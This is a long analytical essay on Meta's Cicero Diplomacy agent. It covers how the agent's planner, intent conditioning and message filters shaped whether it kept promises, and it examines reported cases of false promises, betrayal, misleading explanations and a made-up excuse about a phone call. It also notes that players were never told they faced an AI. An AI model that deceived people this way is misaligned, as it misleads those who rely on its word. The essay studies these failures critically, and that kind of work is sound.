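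Both raters had co-written the paper, and they had chosen the situations because they were interesting. But they did not know which version had written each message, so they couldn't easily have favoured Cicero.

Adding the intent raised the number of messages consistent with the plan from 105 to 117. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent samples, the true improvement could be from about 2 to 17 percentage points. The model without intents probably scored so high because many messages don't mention the planned moves and the plan is often the obvious one. In a separate measurement, intents lowered the language model's perplexity on human messages from 7.94 to 7.70. It predicted people's words slightly better with intents, which shows that it used them.

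*AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), an article on the website of the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, quotes a harsher view of the ratings from Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation agents there. He said the finding that about 10% of Cicero's messages were inconsistent with its plan or the position "suggests it's saying a lot of crap." The exact figures were 7% for the plan and 13% for the position, but they describe unfiltered drafts. Human opponents saw only the messages that passed the filters.

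One filter looked specifically for contradictions between a draft and the plan. A network that predicts moves from conversations estimated the probability of Cicero's planned action, a, before and after adding the draft message, m, to the conversation, c:

Δ = P(a | c + m) − P(a | c)

If Δ fell below −0.005, Cicero discarded the draft. For example, a promise to stay out of Burgundy makes a move there look less likely, so the filter should reject that promise when Cicero is planning the move.

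The team set this threshold using 1,013 messages that an early version of Cicero had written in five games against people. Annotators found that 20 of them contradicted the intent, and the filter caught 13 of these (65%). It also rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 18 consistent messages for every contradiction it caught. These false alarms did little harm. An expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero found that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but that they were usually poor or vague anyway. The expert found no case where the filter blocked an inconsistent message that would have helped Cicero. In the league games, the filter rejected 18.8% of the drafts.

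The main paper and the supplement describe the 24% differently. Bakhtin and colleagues say the filter removed 24% of all messages, while Brown and colleagues say it removed 24% of the "other" messages, those without a contradiction. Since only 20 of the 1,013 messages contained a contradiction, the two readings differ by less than a percentage point.

A more important difference between the two accounts is that the main paper calls the 1,013 messages a test set, but according to the supplement, the team used them to choose the filter's threshold. Doing so tends to make a filter look better than it is. There were also only 20 contradictions, so catching 13 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

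If we take the figures at face value, the filter would have let through 7 contradictions among about 760 accepted messages. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game in the league, so at a similar rate, roughly one message per game would have contradicted its current plan. This is a rough estimate, because the final version may have made fewer such errors than the early one.

The filter also tested only Cicero's own action for the current turn, so it ignored promises about later turns. It may also have let through false messages that hid a surprise attack. The description suggests that the score is a plain difference in probabilities. If so, when the network gives a planned attack only a 0.3% chance, no message can lower that chance by the 0.5 percentage points needed for a rejection. Jonathan Gray, another member of the team, said on Reddit that the filter removed "the most egregious cases".

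Another 16 networks filtered out nonsense. The team trained them to tell real human messages from damaged ones. In some of the damaged messages, the team replaced one place name with another, such as Paris with Picardy. For others, it blanked out half the words and had a weaker model fill them in, or deleted earlier messages so that the reply no longer made sense. One network specialised in words such as "can't" and "won't", where a small mistake can reverse a promise.

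Cicero rejected a draft if any of the 16 networks flagged it, and they rejected 53% of the drafts in the league. On a set of 362 messages, they caught 83% of the nonsense. Twelve of the networks also took the intent as input, so they could learn to reject a message that named the wrong move, and they probably caught some contradictions too. But the networks screened for messages a person would be unlikely to write, so they could miss fluent false promises, which people often write.

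### What "largely honest and helpful" covered

Bakhtin and colleagues say they reached human-level performance by using the planner to keep Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Given how Cicero worked, "honest" here means that its messages usually matched its plan for the current turn. Cicero could still change that plan or withhold information that mattered to other players. Its helpfulness was also limited, because it chose its suggestions based on its own expected score.

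*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis making a similar claim, that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" because all its messages matched what it currently planned, although its plans sometimes changed. This describes the design fairly, but "all" is too strong for the results, because the filter missed some contradictions.

Cicero's filters blocked some messages that contradicted its plan, but none of them checked whether a message would mislead the person reading it. Cicero had no bar on lying or deceit, although *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes it as "explicitly barred from lying and deceit", and Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reports that its designers made it "totally honest".

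The developers' stated reasons for wanting Cicero to be honest were mostly about winning. On Reddit, team member Alexander Miller said that the best Diplomacy players lie very rarely because lying destroys trust. Andrew Goff, an expert player and co-author of the paper, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie. He added that revealing an attack to its victim did Cicero little harm, because the victim couldn't be sure the warning was true, and if it was, Cicero's later promises not to attack became more believable. Goff gave no figures to support these claims.

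The supplement gives two main reasons for using planned moves as intents. The planner can suggest moves that would benefit both players, and the language model does not have to learn which moves are legal and sensible. The supplement also says that the planner chooses a single action for Cicero in order to avoid inconsistency between its words and its behaviour, but it does not list honesty as one of the two main reasons.

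Cicero's developers concluded that honesty was the better strategy, and they built this into Cicero by always putting its real planned action into the intent. Goff also told Vice that Cicero itself had learned, as the best human players do, that lies are a poor strategy. But the language model was not rewarded for the results of its messages, so it could not have learned whether lying worked.

Cicero's language model was trained to write messages that matched the intent it was given, and it usually did. A developer could therefore make it write false promises without retraining it, by supplying a false intent and switching off the filter that compares messages with the real plan. In their discussion of ethics, Brown and colleagues say that people could use this way of controlling a model's dialogue to teach somebody a new skill or to defraud them.

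## What decided whether Cicero kept its word?

Cicero's planner chose its moves, so it also determined whether Cicero kept its word. The planner had no rule about keeping promises. A promise affected Cicero's moves only by changing a model's estimate of what a person would do next, and the planner gave that estimate little weight compared with the expected score.

### Predicting the other players

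The planner used an algorithm called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They wanted programs that played well but also played like people. Models trained only by imitation tend to be weaker than the experts they imitate, at least in games that need a lot of planning. Self-play tends to produce strong moves that people find hard to follow.

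piKL assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to do what people usually do. The anchor policy supplies the second part. It is a network's prediction of what a person would do in this position after these conversations. For each player i, piKL looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

U = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

A policy gives a probability for each set of orders that the player might submit. The first term, u, is the player's expected score if the others follow their own policies, π₋ᵢ. The second term is a penalty for departing from the anchor policy τᵢ. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy is from the anchor policy, and is zero if the two are identical. The anchor strength λ sets how large the penalty is for a given departure. piKL predicts that the player will do roughly what people usually do if λ is large, and will go for the highest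 score, even if that means an unusual move, if λ is small.

The calculation runs in rounds because each player's best move depends on everyone else's. In each round, piKL calculates the average score Q that each action has earned against the moves predicted so far. It multiplies each action's anchor probability by e^(Q/λ), rescales the results to add up to 1, and averages them into its running prediction. Cicero ran 256 rounds for each opponent.

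Suppose England has told Cicero it will leave the English Channel. The anchor policy gives a 90% chance that England will leave and a 10% chance that it will attack, but attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.02. If we hold everyone else's moves fixed, a λ of 0.3 raises the predicted chance of an attack to only 11%. With a λ of 0.01 it rises to 45%, and with 0.001 an attack is almost certain.

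Cicero had no way to determine which λ described England best, so it sampled from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. In this example, the average chance of attack across these values is about 47%. Cicero gave a promise less weight when the other player could gain by breaking it. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that Cicero had no separate test for deceptive incoming messages.

Jacob and colleagues found some support for this picture of how people play. In chess, an imitation model correctly predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated around 1900. Combining the same model with a search for good moves raised that to up to 54.3%. People calculate as well as follow habits, so adding a little score-seeking made the predictions more accurate.

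Cicero predicted each opponent's moves from its conversation with that opponent. England couldn't react to a plan that Cicero had discussed privately with Germany, so the prediction for England had to leave that plan out. Cicero then sampled 1,000 combinations of moves for the other six players and gave more weight to those that fitted together as if the players had coordinated.

### What a promise was worth

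Having predicted the others, Cicero chose its own action a by maximising

u(a) + λ × log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score if it plays a, τ(a) is the probability that a person in Cicero's position would play a after the same conversations, and log is the natural logarithm. If Cicero had promised to leave the Channel, the anchor policy would normally give a higher probability to leaving, because people often keep such promises.

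Suppose the conversation makes the promised move 100 times more likely than an attack. When Cicero compares the two, the promised move then gets a bonus of 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. That is about a tenth of the average player's score, which is 0.143 because seven players share a total of 1. Cicero attacks if doing so would raise its expected score by more than 0.014.

Stronger assurances add little, because the formula uses a logarithm. A promise that made the move 1,000 times likelier would be worth 0.021.

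By comparison, one supply centre can be worth several times as much. Suppose it is the last turn, Cicero holds 10 centres, and the three other surviving players hold 8 each. Taking one centre from an ally would raise Cicero's share of the score from 34.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 0.064. The conversation would have to make the promised move over a billion times more likely than the attack to outweigh that gain. Earlier in the game, a captured centre usually adds less to the expected score, because Cicero may lose it again.

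Promises could also protect an ally by limiting the planner's options. The planner collected 60 candidate sets of orders for each player and kept the 35 that the anchor policy rated most likely. If a promise made the anchor policy rate an attack as very unlikely, the attack might not be among those 35.

Cicero's word probably had the most influence on its moves in the opening. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues say they multiplied the anchor strengths by ten on the first turn so that Cicero would vary its openings as people do. If they also multiplied the λ for Cicero's own move, as their explanation suggests, a hundredfold preference would have been worth 0.138, almost as much as an average player's score.

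Using a high λ throughout the game could make Cicero imitate people even when doing so leads to a bad move. Meta gives the example of a player who tells the agent, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" People mostly write such messages when there really was an agreement, so a model that only imitates people may move out of Paris even if that is a blunder.

The team saw a similar effect in a test position. An imitation model playing England put the chance of convoying an army to Norway at 94%. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the model put the chance of Belgium at 85%. Even if the other 15% all went to Norway, Cicero's rule would add only about 0.005 in favour of Belgium, so Cicero would still go to Norway if it expected to score slightly better there.

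The formula treats Cicero's own promises and other players' claims the same way, because both work by changing τ. If the developers had raised λ to make Cicero keep its promises, other players could also have talked it into bad moves more easily. To avoid that side effect, the developers would have needed a separate term for promises and a way to recognise them. None of the models listed in the supplement records what Cicero has promised.

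The team also tied Cicero's own moves less closely to human habits than the moves Cicero predicted for other players. Five of the six values that Cicero used to predict opponents were above 0.003, and the highest was 100 times as large. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this let dialogue shape what Cicero expected of others while leaving Cicero freer to avoid poor moves that people usually make. As a result, Cicero generally expected others to keep their promises even when the gain from breaking them would have been large enough for Cicero to break its own.

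For example, if a promise had made a move 100 times more likely, a gain of 0.02 would be enough for Cicero to break it. At four of the six values, Cicero would predict that an opponent in the same situation would keep the promise more than half the time.

### Changing the plan after the promise

Cicero could make a sincere promise and later break it, because it recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message. This let it respond to what people told it. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to give up Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

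The same flexibility meant that a third player could lead Cicero to break a promise. In the invented example below, Cicero is France and has just told England that it will leave the Channel. The promise makes leaving 100 times more likely than attacking, so the planner in effect subtracts 0.014 from the value of an attack.

| Moment | Expected score if France leaves | Expected score if France attacks | Attack after the deduction | Cicero's plan |
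|---|---|---|---|---|
| France has just promised to leave | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.181 | Leave |
| Germany offers a little help against England | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.196 | Leave |
| Germany offers more help | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.206 | Attack |

Cicero keeps its promise after Germany's first offer but breaks it after the second. In a real game, the deduction might also shrink, since a person who had just agreed on an attack with Germany would be more likely to carry it out. Cicero plays the last plan it calculated before the turn ends, so a French fleet attacks London even though Cicero's message to England was true when Cicero sent it.

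Cicero would probably not send England a correction. The network that helped decide whether Cicero wrote to a player took the conversation and the position as input, but not Cicero's plan, so a change of plan did not by itself prompt a message. Bakhtin and colleagues added rules that made Cicero start conversations in certain cases, such as when its first plan of the turn involved supporting the other player, but they describe no rule for warning a player who was relying on an old plan.

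Cicero's broken commitments followed from a rule that let it drop a promise for a modest gain and gave it no reason to tell anyone. It is therefore misleading to call them accidents, as Andrew Goff did on Reddit from the MetaAI_Official account. He said that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages and then changed its plan.

The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* makes a similar objection. It compares two people who each agree to share a flat with someone and then get a job offer in another town. One tells their future flatmate at once, while the other says nothing for weeks. Both change their minds, but only the first treats the agreement as something the flatmate was relying on. The essay adds that Cicero never gave such warnings, but it offers no count. "Never" may be too strong, because Goff told Vice that Cicero sometimes openly announced an attack to its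 target.

Cicero's design gives little support for the essay's further suggestion that Cicero "gamed" a loosely written rule against backstabbing. The planner had no such rule to get around, and it chose moves exactly as its formula required. The developers left the gap by requiring only that a message match the plan at the moment it was sent.

### The missing cost of betrayal

Good human players keep many promises because they will need the same ally again. A league game had up to 16 turns in which units could move, so a player betrayed in the third year had several years left to take revenge or stop cooperating. Cicero's planner took little account of these later consequences.

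Cicero estimated future scores with a value function that received the board position and recent orders but none of the conversation. If France attacked England in two games with identical boards and orders, the value function would give both games the same expected score, even if France had promised peace in one and said nothing in the other. England would have more reason to distrust France in the game with the broken promise.

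Cicero could still rate an attack as a bad move for other reasons. Noam Brown, posting on Reddit from the MetaAI_Official account, said that agents trained purely through self-play failed to anticipate human behaviour such as retaliation, which was one reason for using human data. Because Cicero's value function learned from simulated players who stayed close to human play, it could have picked up that people often retaliate when attacked, but not that they retaliate harder after a broken promise.

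Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero modeled only how dialogue would affect the current turn's moves, not how it might affect relationships over the rest of the game. They suggest that modeling these longer-term effects might let it use dialogue more strategically. This might have made Cicero more reliable, but it might also have taught it to build trust and then exploit it at the best moment.

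The λ term was a poor substitute for counting the future cooperation that a broken promise would lose. Suppose that breaking a promise to England would lower France's score by 0.03 through lost cooperation over the coming years. France should then keep its promise unless it can gain more than 0.03 by breaking it, even if it cares only about its own score. With a hundredfold preference for the promised move, Cicero would break the promise for any gain above 0.014. It would still require that much on the last turn, when there is no future cooperation to lose. The anchor policy might partly correct for this, if it had learned that people betray each other more often near the end.

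Cicero had even less basis for its promises about later turns, because its intents for those turns came from imitation, without any planning. When the promised turn arrived, the planner started again from scratch, and the old promise could influence it only if that conversation was still in the anchor model's input. Emily Dinan, another member of the team, said on Reddit that the models typically received only a few turns of dialogue. An older promise could therefore stop affecting Cicero's decisions altogether, while the person who received it still remembered it.

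*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero's play against people, describes the agent's communication as more transactional than that of top human players, who put more effort into building alliances. We would expect this from a planner that considers each turn's conversation mainly for its immediate effect, though other parts of the design could also have contributed.

### Leaving out what would help the victim

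The expected score influenced Cicero's messages as well as its moves, through a filter meant to stop it from giving away its plans. Bakhtin and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who honestly announces "rock" will lose.

The language model drafted eight messages. For each draft, Cicero predicted how the recipient would move after reading it and calculated the expected score of its own planned action against those moves. If the scores for the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter dropped the worst three drafts and picked one of the other five at random. The team set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. Experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time.

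Suppose France plans to attack London, and three of its eight drafts to England mention the attack. England would probably defend London after reading any of them, which would lower France's expected score. The filter drops those three, and Cicero sends one of the others, perhaps a question about Russia. That message needn't contain anything false. The language model wrote all eight drafts to fit the real plan, and the filter could only remove drafts, so it usually led Cicero to withhold information.

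But the filter didn't measure honesty. A draft that falsely promised to stay away from London would probably get a high score, because England might then leave London undefended. The filter that compared messages with the plan was supposed to catch such a draft, but it missed some contradictions. If it missed this one, dropping three other drafts would raise the false promise's chance of being sent from one in eight to one in five.

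That is still much weaker pressure than in the 2017 bots, which always sent the draft with the highest simulated score. Bakhtin and colleagues rejected only the worst messages because this prevented the biggest blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. This choice also limited how much Cicero could gain from a misleading draft.

It may also help to explain Goff's remark to Vice that Cicero learned on its own not to volunteer information, but would usually answer a specific question honestly. If England asks directly about London, most of the drafts may mention the attack. If six of the eight do, at least three of them will remain after filtering. It is doubtful that Cicero learned to withhold information on its own, though, because the language model had learned from people who often kept their plans to themselves, and the developers had added a filter that favoured doing so.

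### Staying close to people who betray

The team kept Cicero's play close to human play because its earlier self-play agent, DORA, had done badly with people. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, which played Diplomacy without conversation. DORA reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, it learned a style radically different from that of agents trained on human games. A single DORA agent playing with six of those agents did no better than average.

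DORA had similar trouble against people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, entered several agents in a tournament against 62 people, again without conversation. DORA scored 13% on average, slightly below an equal share. Two versions of Diplodocus, an agent trained with a form of piKL to stay close to human play, scored 26% and 27%. Each agent played only 50 games, but the gap between DORA and Diplodocus is several times the reported standard error.

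Cicero's developers took the same approach in its self-play, with λ fixed at 0.03. They anchored the simulated players to a model of the combinations of moves that all seven people in a game tend to make. Human players coordinate by talking, so their recorded moves reflect their conversations, and the team could capture some of the effects of dialogue without simulating any. This training raised Cicero's score against six imitation agents to 32.0%, from 25.8% with a value function trained only on human games.

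But human play includes betrayal. *A few key signs betray betrayal*, a Science News article about research on online Diplomacy games, quotes an exchange in which Austria calls an ally's plan "perfect" and promises to follow through. Austria then invades the ally's territory. The researchers found that players' messages tended to become more positive shortly before they betrayed someone. A model trained on such games will learn that people sometimes attack after a warm promise.

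Cicero's anchor policy therefore predicted how often people kept their promises, rather than setting a standard that they should. If people in a given position break a promise 5% of the time, keeping it is 19 times as likely as breaking it, and Cicero's rule makes keeping it worth about 0.009. If they break it half the time, the rule gives keeping it no value.

The developers could have trained a separate anchor policy for Cicero's own moves on the "truthful" subset of games, which they used only to label intents. If this made keeping the promise 1,000 times more likely than breaking it, the promise would be worth 0.021 instead of 0.009. That would protect more promises, but the gain of 0.064 from one centre on the last turn would still outweigh it. Making the training data more honest has a limited effect when the planner gives so little weight to the policy learned from it.

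The planner also doesn't reproduce the human rate of betrayal. People who break a certain kind of promise 5% of the time may do so because of temperament, mistakes or a grudge. Cicero always picks the action with the highest total, so in the same position it would break the promise whenever the gain exceeded 0.009 and otherwise keep it. Whether it betrayed people more or less often than they betrayed each other therefore depended on how often a large enough gain was available.

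## Which false promises did Cicero make, and what caused them?

Cicero's planner could break a promise for a modest gain, and its language model sometimes strayed from the plan, so its game records should contain broken promises and a few outright lies. Park and colleagues searched the records and reported both in a survey posted in 2023 and published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. They describe four cases and call Cicero "an expert liar". The cases have different causes, and only one is good evidence that Cicero made a promise it already planned to break.

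Peter Park started looking into Cicero because of the phrase "largely honest and helpful" in Meta's paper. Aron reports in *AI already 'skilled' at deception; should we be worried?* that Park found the phrase "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", since Diplomacy players gain by betraying their allies at the right moment.

Park and colleagues also test Mike Lewis's 2022 statement on Twitter that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", taking "backstab" to mean attacking an ally. Their survey leaves out a further part of the statement, "sometimes it changes its mind...", which Rock Paper Shotgun quotes in *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. A promise that Cicero was already planning to break would contradict the full statement, but an attack on an ally doesn't, because the plan may have changed after the promise.

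Meta published records of the games in its code repository, *diplomacy cicero*, but included only conversations with players who had agreed to their release. Park and colleagues print only selected messages. If a third player's message changed Cicero's plan, that message could be missing from both sources.

Bakhtin and colleagues admit in Meta's paper that Cicero occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans", although *We need to talk about Cicero* says the paper mentioned no misbehaviour. The example of a contradiction in their supplement is harmless, and comes from a game against one of the authors. Cicero, playing Austria, suggested that Italy move to Venice, and later told Italy it didn't like the move.

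### The North Sea

In game 438141, Cicero played France, and people played England and Germany. According to Park and colleagues' summary of their survey, Cicero first proposed to Germany that one of them invade England's North Sea, and Germany agreed to invade. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea". After England accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

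Meta had acknowledged that Cicero might keep an attack secret from its target. Here it went further and told the target to expect help.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned with Germany to betray England before allying with England. The order of the messages rules out a single change of mind, but Cicero could have changed its mind twice.

| Moment | If Cicero's plan stayed the same | If Cicero's plan changed twice |
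|---|---|---|
| Germany agrees to invade | Leave England unsupported | Leave England unsupported |
| Cicero promises England support | Leave England unsupported, so the promise is a lie | Support England, so the promise is true |
| Cicero tells Germany to move in | Leave England unsupported | Leave England unsupported, so Cicero is now breaking its promise |

Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message, so two changes were possible. England's acceptance could easily have caused the second. A player who expects French support has less reason to protect the fleet with other units, so an attack is more likely to succeed and may be more attractive to France.

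The first change is harder to explain. Germany had just accepted Cicero's proposal, and the anchor policy would normally favour orders that fitted such an agreement. Park and colleagues describe no message that gave Cicero a reason to switch to helping England.

Another possible explanation is that each of Cicero's conversations in the league ran on its own machine. Bakhtin and colleagues say that writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, so the machine writing to England could have started from a plan that Cicero made before Germany agreed to the invasion. Two machines might also have held different plans at the same moment, because planning relied on random samples and two sets of orders could be almost equally good. In that case, the promise to England would have matched the plan on the machine that wrote it, but not the plan on the machine writing to Germany.

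The time between the messages would help test this. If Cicero wrote to England several minutes after Germany agreed, slow drafting couldn't explain the promise.

The remaining explanation is that Cicero planned all along not to support England, and its language model wrote a promise that contradicted the plan. The training data gives one reason this might happen. Suppose that in a recorded human game, France agrees with Germany to attack the North Sea, then promises England to support the fleet there. To label the promise with an intent, the intent model read all of France's conversations up to that point, including the one with Germany. The invented messages in which both sides confirmed their orders made it more likely to predict support for England, but the plot with Germany made it more likely to predict an attack. If the intent model predicted an attack, the language model would learn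 from an example in which a player planning to attack England promises to help it.

The labelling method was meant to prevent this kind of example. It should have worked best when a player made a single false promise and told nobody the real plan. It was probably less reliable when a player told two people incompatible things, as Cicero did in the North Sea case.

The filter that compared drafts with the plan should have stopped the promise, but it missed some contradictions and may have been especially weak here. If the network's input already contains a plot against England, a later promise from France to England may hardly change its prediction of France's orders. The filter would then let the promise through.

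The intent may not have ruled out the promise. For a message to England, it listed orders for France and England but not for Germany, so it contained nothing about the invasion. In their survey, Park and colleagues also describe the promise as a conditional one, to defend England if anyone invaded, and a list of orders can't express a condition. But because players submit their orders simultaneously, France could keep the promise that turn only by ordering the support in advance. If Cicero's plan didn't include that order, the promise contradicted the plan.

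Imperfect control is therefore the most likely explanation, since it doesn't require an unexplained switch to England's side. We can't be sure, because Park and colleagues argue from the messages and not from a record of the orders Cicero was planning when it wrote them.

### Was the deception premeditated?

Park and colleagues call the promise "premeditated deception" and write that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance so that England would leave itself undefended. That is true only if Cicero chose the promise because of the false belief it would create.

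No part of Cicero's published design planned a series of messages like this, because the planner chose orders and considered dialogue only for its effect on the current turn.

The filter that removed messages likely to lose Cicero points came closest to planning a deception, because it could discard drafts that warned England and so make a reassuring one more likely to be sent. But it could only choose among drafts the language model had already written, and could not make the model propose a fake alliance.

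Cicero's last message is the most incriminating, because it told Germany that England expected Cicero's support. It's still weaker evidence that the promise had been a trick than the same message from a person, which we would take as an admission. The language model's input included the conversation in which England accepted the offer, and the model had been trained on messages from people who plot with one player against another. It could therefore have written the message even if Cicero hadn't made the promise to trick England. The message does suggest that by then Cicero was planning to leave England unsupported, and it used England's mistake to encourage Germany to attack.

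*We need to talk about Cicero* considers a similar defence, in which Cicero's plan changes between messages and its last message only describes what England still believes. The essay concedes that this is technically possible but calls it an "absurd" way to think about deception. It argues that what happens inside the model matters much less than whether the messages and moves look strategically deceptive and harm another player.

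That is a reasonable standard for England, which would be equally exposed whatever the cause of a false promise. A developer has more reason to care about the cause. If Cicero's plan kept changing, the developer could make Cicero keep its commitments or warn the people relying on them. If the language model's messages contradicted the plan, the developer would need better labels or a better filter. None of these remedies would be enough for an agent that worked out which lies would help it win.

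Park told Aron that AI systems generally learn to deceive when deception brings the best results in training. This explanation fits the 2017 bots better than Cicero, whose language model was never rewarded for winning. The model could have learned to make false promises by imitating people, a risk that Cicero's developers had anticipated and tried to prevent.

### A demilitarised zone and a pact with Russia

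In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which both players promise to keep their units out of. It then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal, but don't say that Cicero intended it from the start.

A change of plan could easily explain this case. Cicero may have planned to stay out of the zone when it made the agreement, then found an attack with Germany more valuable. If so, it would have broken a commitment but not lied.

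The agreement may also have promised more than Cicero had planned. A demilitarised zone (DMZ) is usually meant to last for several turns, but Cicero took its intents for later turns from a model that imitated people. *We need to talk about Cicero* cites a commenter who suggests that when Cicero wrote "I will keep Gal a DMZ" ("Gal" is Galicia, a region between Austria and Russia), it might only have been repeating what winning players write in that position. That suggestion is too sweeping for the current turn, because Cicero's planned orders did influence its messages about that turn, but it fairly describes how Cicero made promises about later turns.

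The developers gave Cicero some encouragement to make such offers. Before its first message of each game, they added two messages by expert players to the language model's input as examples of good style. In one published sample, Austria tells Germany that it's happy to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia demilitarised and asks Germany to let it know if it can ever help. In a blind test with 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the ones written with this prompting 73% of the time. The prompts made Cicero a more appealing ally, but its planner couldn't represent a general offer of help, so it had no way to keep one.

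In the third case, Cicero was playing Austria. Park and colleagues, citing Belfield (2022), say that it made a non-aggression agreement with Russia and then attacked. This too could be a change of plan or a promise about later turns with no plan behind it. We can't tell which, because Park and colleagues don't give the agreement's wording or say how long before the attack Cicero made it.

When Russia asked Cicero why it had attacked, Cicero replied that, "to be honest", it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The language model that wrote this reply could see the recent moves and conversations, but not the expected scores that led Cicero's planner to attack, or the planner's earlier predictions of what Russia would do. Park and colleagues present the reply as Cicero explaining its deception, but even if Cicero had predicted a Russian attack,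 the explanation would have been right only by coincidence.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions. One of the 16 networks that filtered out nonsense specialised in explanations. To train it, the team took the beginnings of human messages, such as "I moved to the English Channel because...", and had a weaker language model finish them. The network learned to distinguish these endings from the human ones. It could reject clumsy explanations, but it couldn't check whether a convincing one gave the real reason for a move.

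Vice reports that a Meta video presented Cicero's apologies and explanations as a strength because they helped it stay on good terms with players it had attacked. But the explanations could also mislead those players about whether Cicero would attack again. If Russia believed that Cicero had attacked out of fear, it might try to reassure Cicero and work with it again, even though Cicero's planner would attack whenever the gain was large enough.

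### The phone call

In the last case, which didn't involve military plans, Cicero's servers went down for 10 minutes during a game, according to Park and colleagues. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues credit the example to Emily Dinan (2022), a member of the Cicero team, so the developers knew about it before the survey appeared.

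Cicero's statement was false, but it neither matched nor contradicted a planned move, because intents contained only orders for units. The language model had learned from people who sometimes leave a game to take a phone call, and it answered as one of them might have.

The developers had noticed that Cicero invented details about its personal life, other games and problems with the website. Players often discuss these things, but Cicero had no information about them. To reduce this, the team compiled a list of about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", and blocked any message that contained one. In a sample of 1,330 drafts from Cicero's first 15 league games, the list blocked 10.

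If the list was already in use when Cicero mentioned the phone call, nothing in the message was on it. The list could block only the inventions the team had thought of, and the team built it from games between copies of Cicero. Copies had little reason to ask each other why they had stopped replying, so those games may never have produced this kind of excuse.

Imitation is enough to explain Cicero's lie about the phone call. The only part of Cicero that compared messages by their likely benefit did so by predicting how they would change the recipient's next moves, and a remark about a phone call would probably have had little effect on those. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a human, but even if it did, that doesn't explain why Cicero wrote it.

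Still, an honest answer about the server failure would have revealed to the player that Cicero was a machine. Meta had decided not to tell players this until the study was over.

### Keeping Cicero's identity secret

The website webDiplomacy told its users that it took part in AI research and that people could play against AI agents in certain game modes. But Bakhtin and colleagues didn't tell Cicero's opponents that their particular game included an AI. The league also hid usernames during play, so players couldn't recognise Cicero from one game to the next.

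The team gives two reasons for this. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In an earlier experiment with Diplomacy without dialogue, several players said they had tried to work out which player was the AI so that they could attack it. If all six opponents targeted an agent, it would score badly however well it negotiated.

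In the 40 games, no player sent a message suggesting they thought they were playing with an AI. After one game, a player said in chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion didn't spread. Bakhtin and colleagues think that the short turns helped hide Cicero's mistakes and that people make similar ones. After the study, they told all the participants about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

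This false belief was more widespread than any that Park and colleagues found in the transcripts. As far as the messages show, all 82 of Cicero's opponents thought it was a person. Training had little to do with this, because the developers chose not to tell players that Cicero was an AI. They also worried that messages sent at an unnatural pace might reveal it. When Meta described Cicero as largely honest, it was referring to what Cicero told players about the game, not to whether they knew it was an AI.

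Bakhtin and colleagues don't recommend such secrecy everywhere. They mention laws requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings as one protection against manipulation. Park and colleagues also call for "bot-or-not" laws, so both groups seem to agree that people outside a game should know when they are dealing with a machine.

### If the game allows lying, what did Cicero do wrong?

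One defence of Cicero is that lying is part of Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues say that players must allow for others being dishonest or changing their plans. England's player knew this and could have ignored Cicero's promise. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that lying in a game that rewards it is "at worst banal" and may simply be rational.

Park and colleagues know this. In the newspaper article *Is AI lying to me?*, Park calls backstabbing "one of the most important concepts in the game". They object to Meta's claim that it had trained Cicero to be honest. In an online summary, Park, Goldstein and colleagues say Meta's own game records show that its claims are false.

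The defence answers the charge that Cicero treated England unfairly, but it doesn't show whether Meta controlled how Cicero bargained. That depends on what Meta was trying to achieve. A developer that sets out to build a ruthless liar and succeeds has good control over its agent, while one that tries to build an honest agent and gets false promises has imperfect control, even if the rules allow every one of those promises.

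The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia are compatible with Lewis's full statement, since he said that Cicero sometimes changed its mind. The promise about the North Sea probably isn't. It is also hard to reconcile with Andrew Goff's remark on Reddit that Cicero lied only by accident, by meaning what it said and then changing its plan. If the language model contradicted the plan, the lie was still an accident, but a change of plan didn't cause it.

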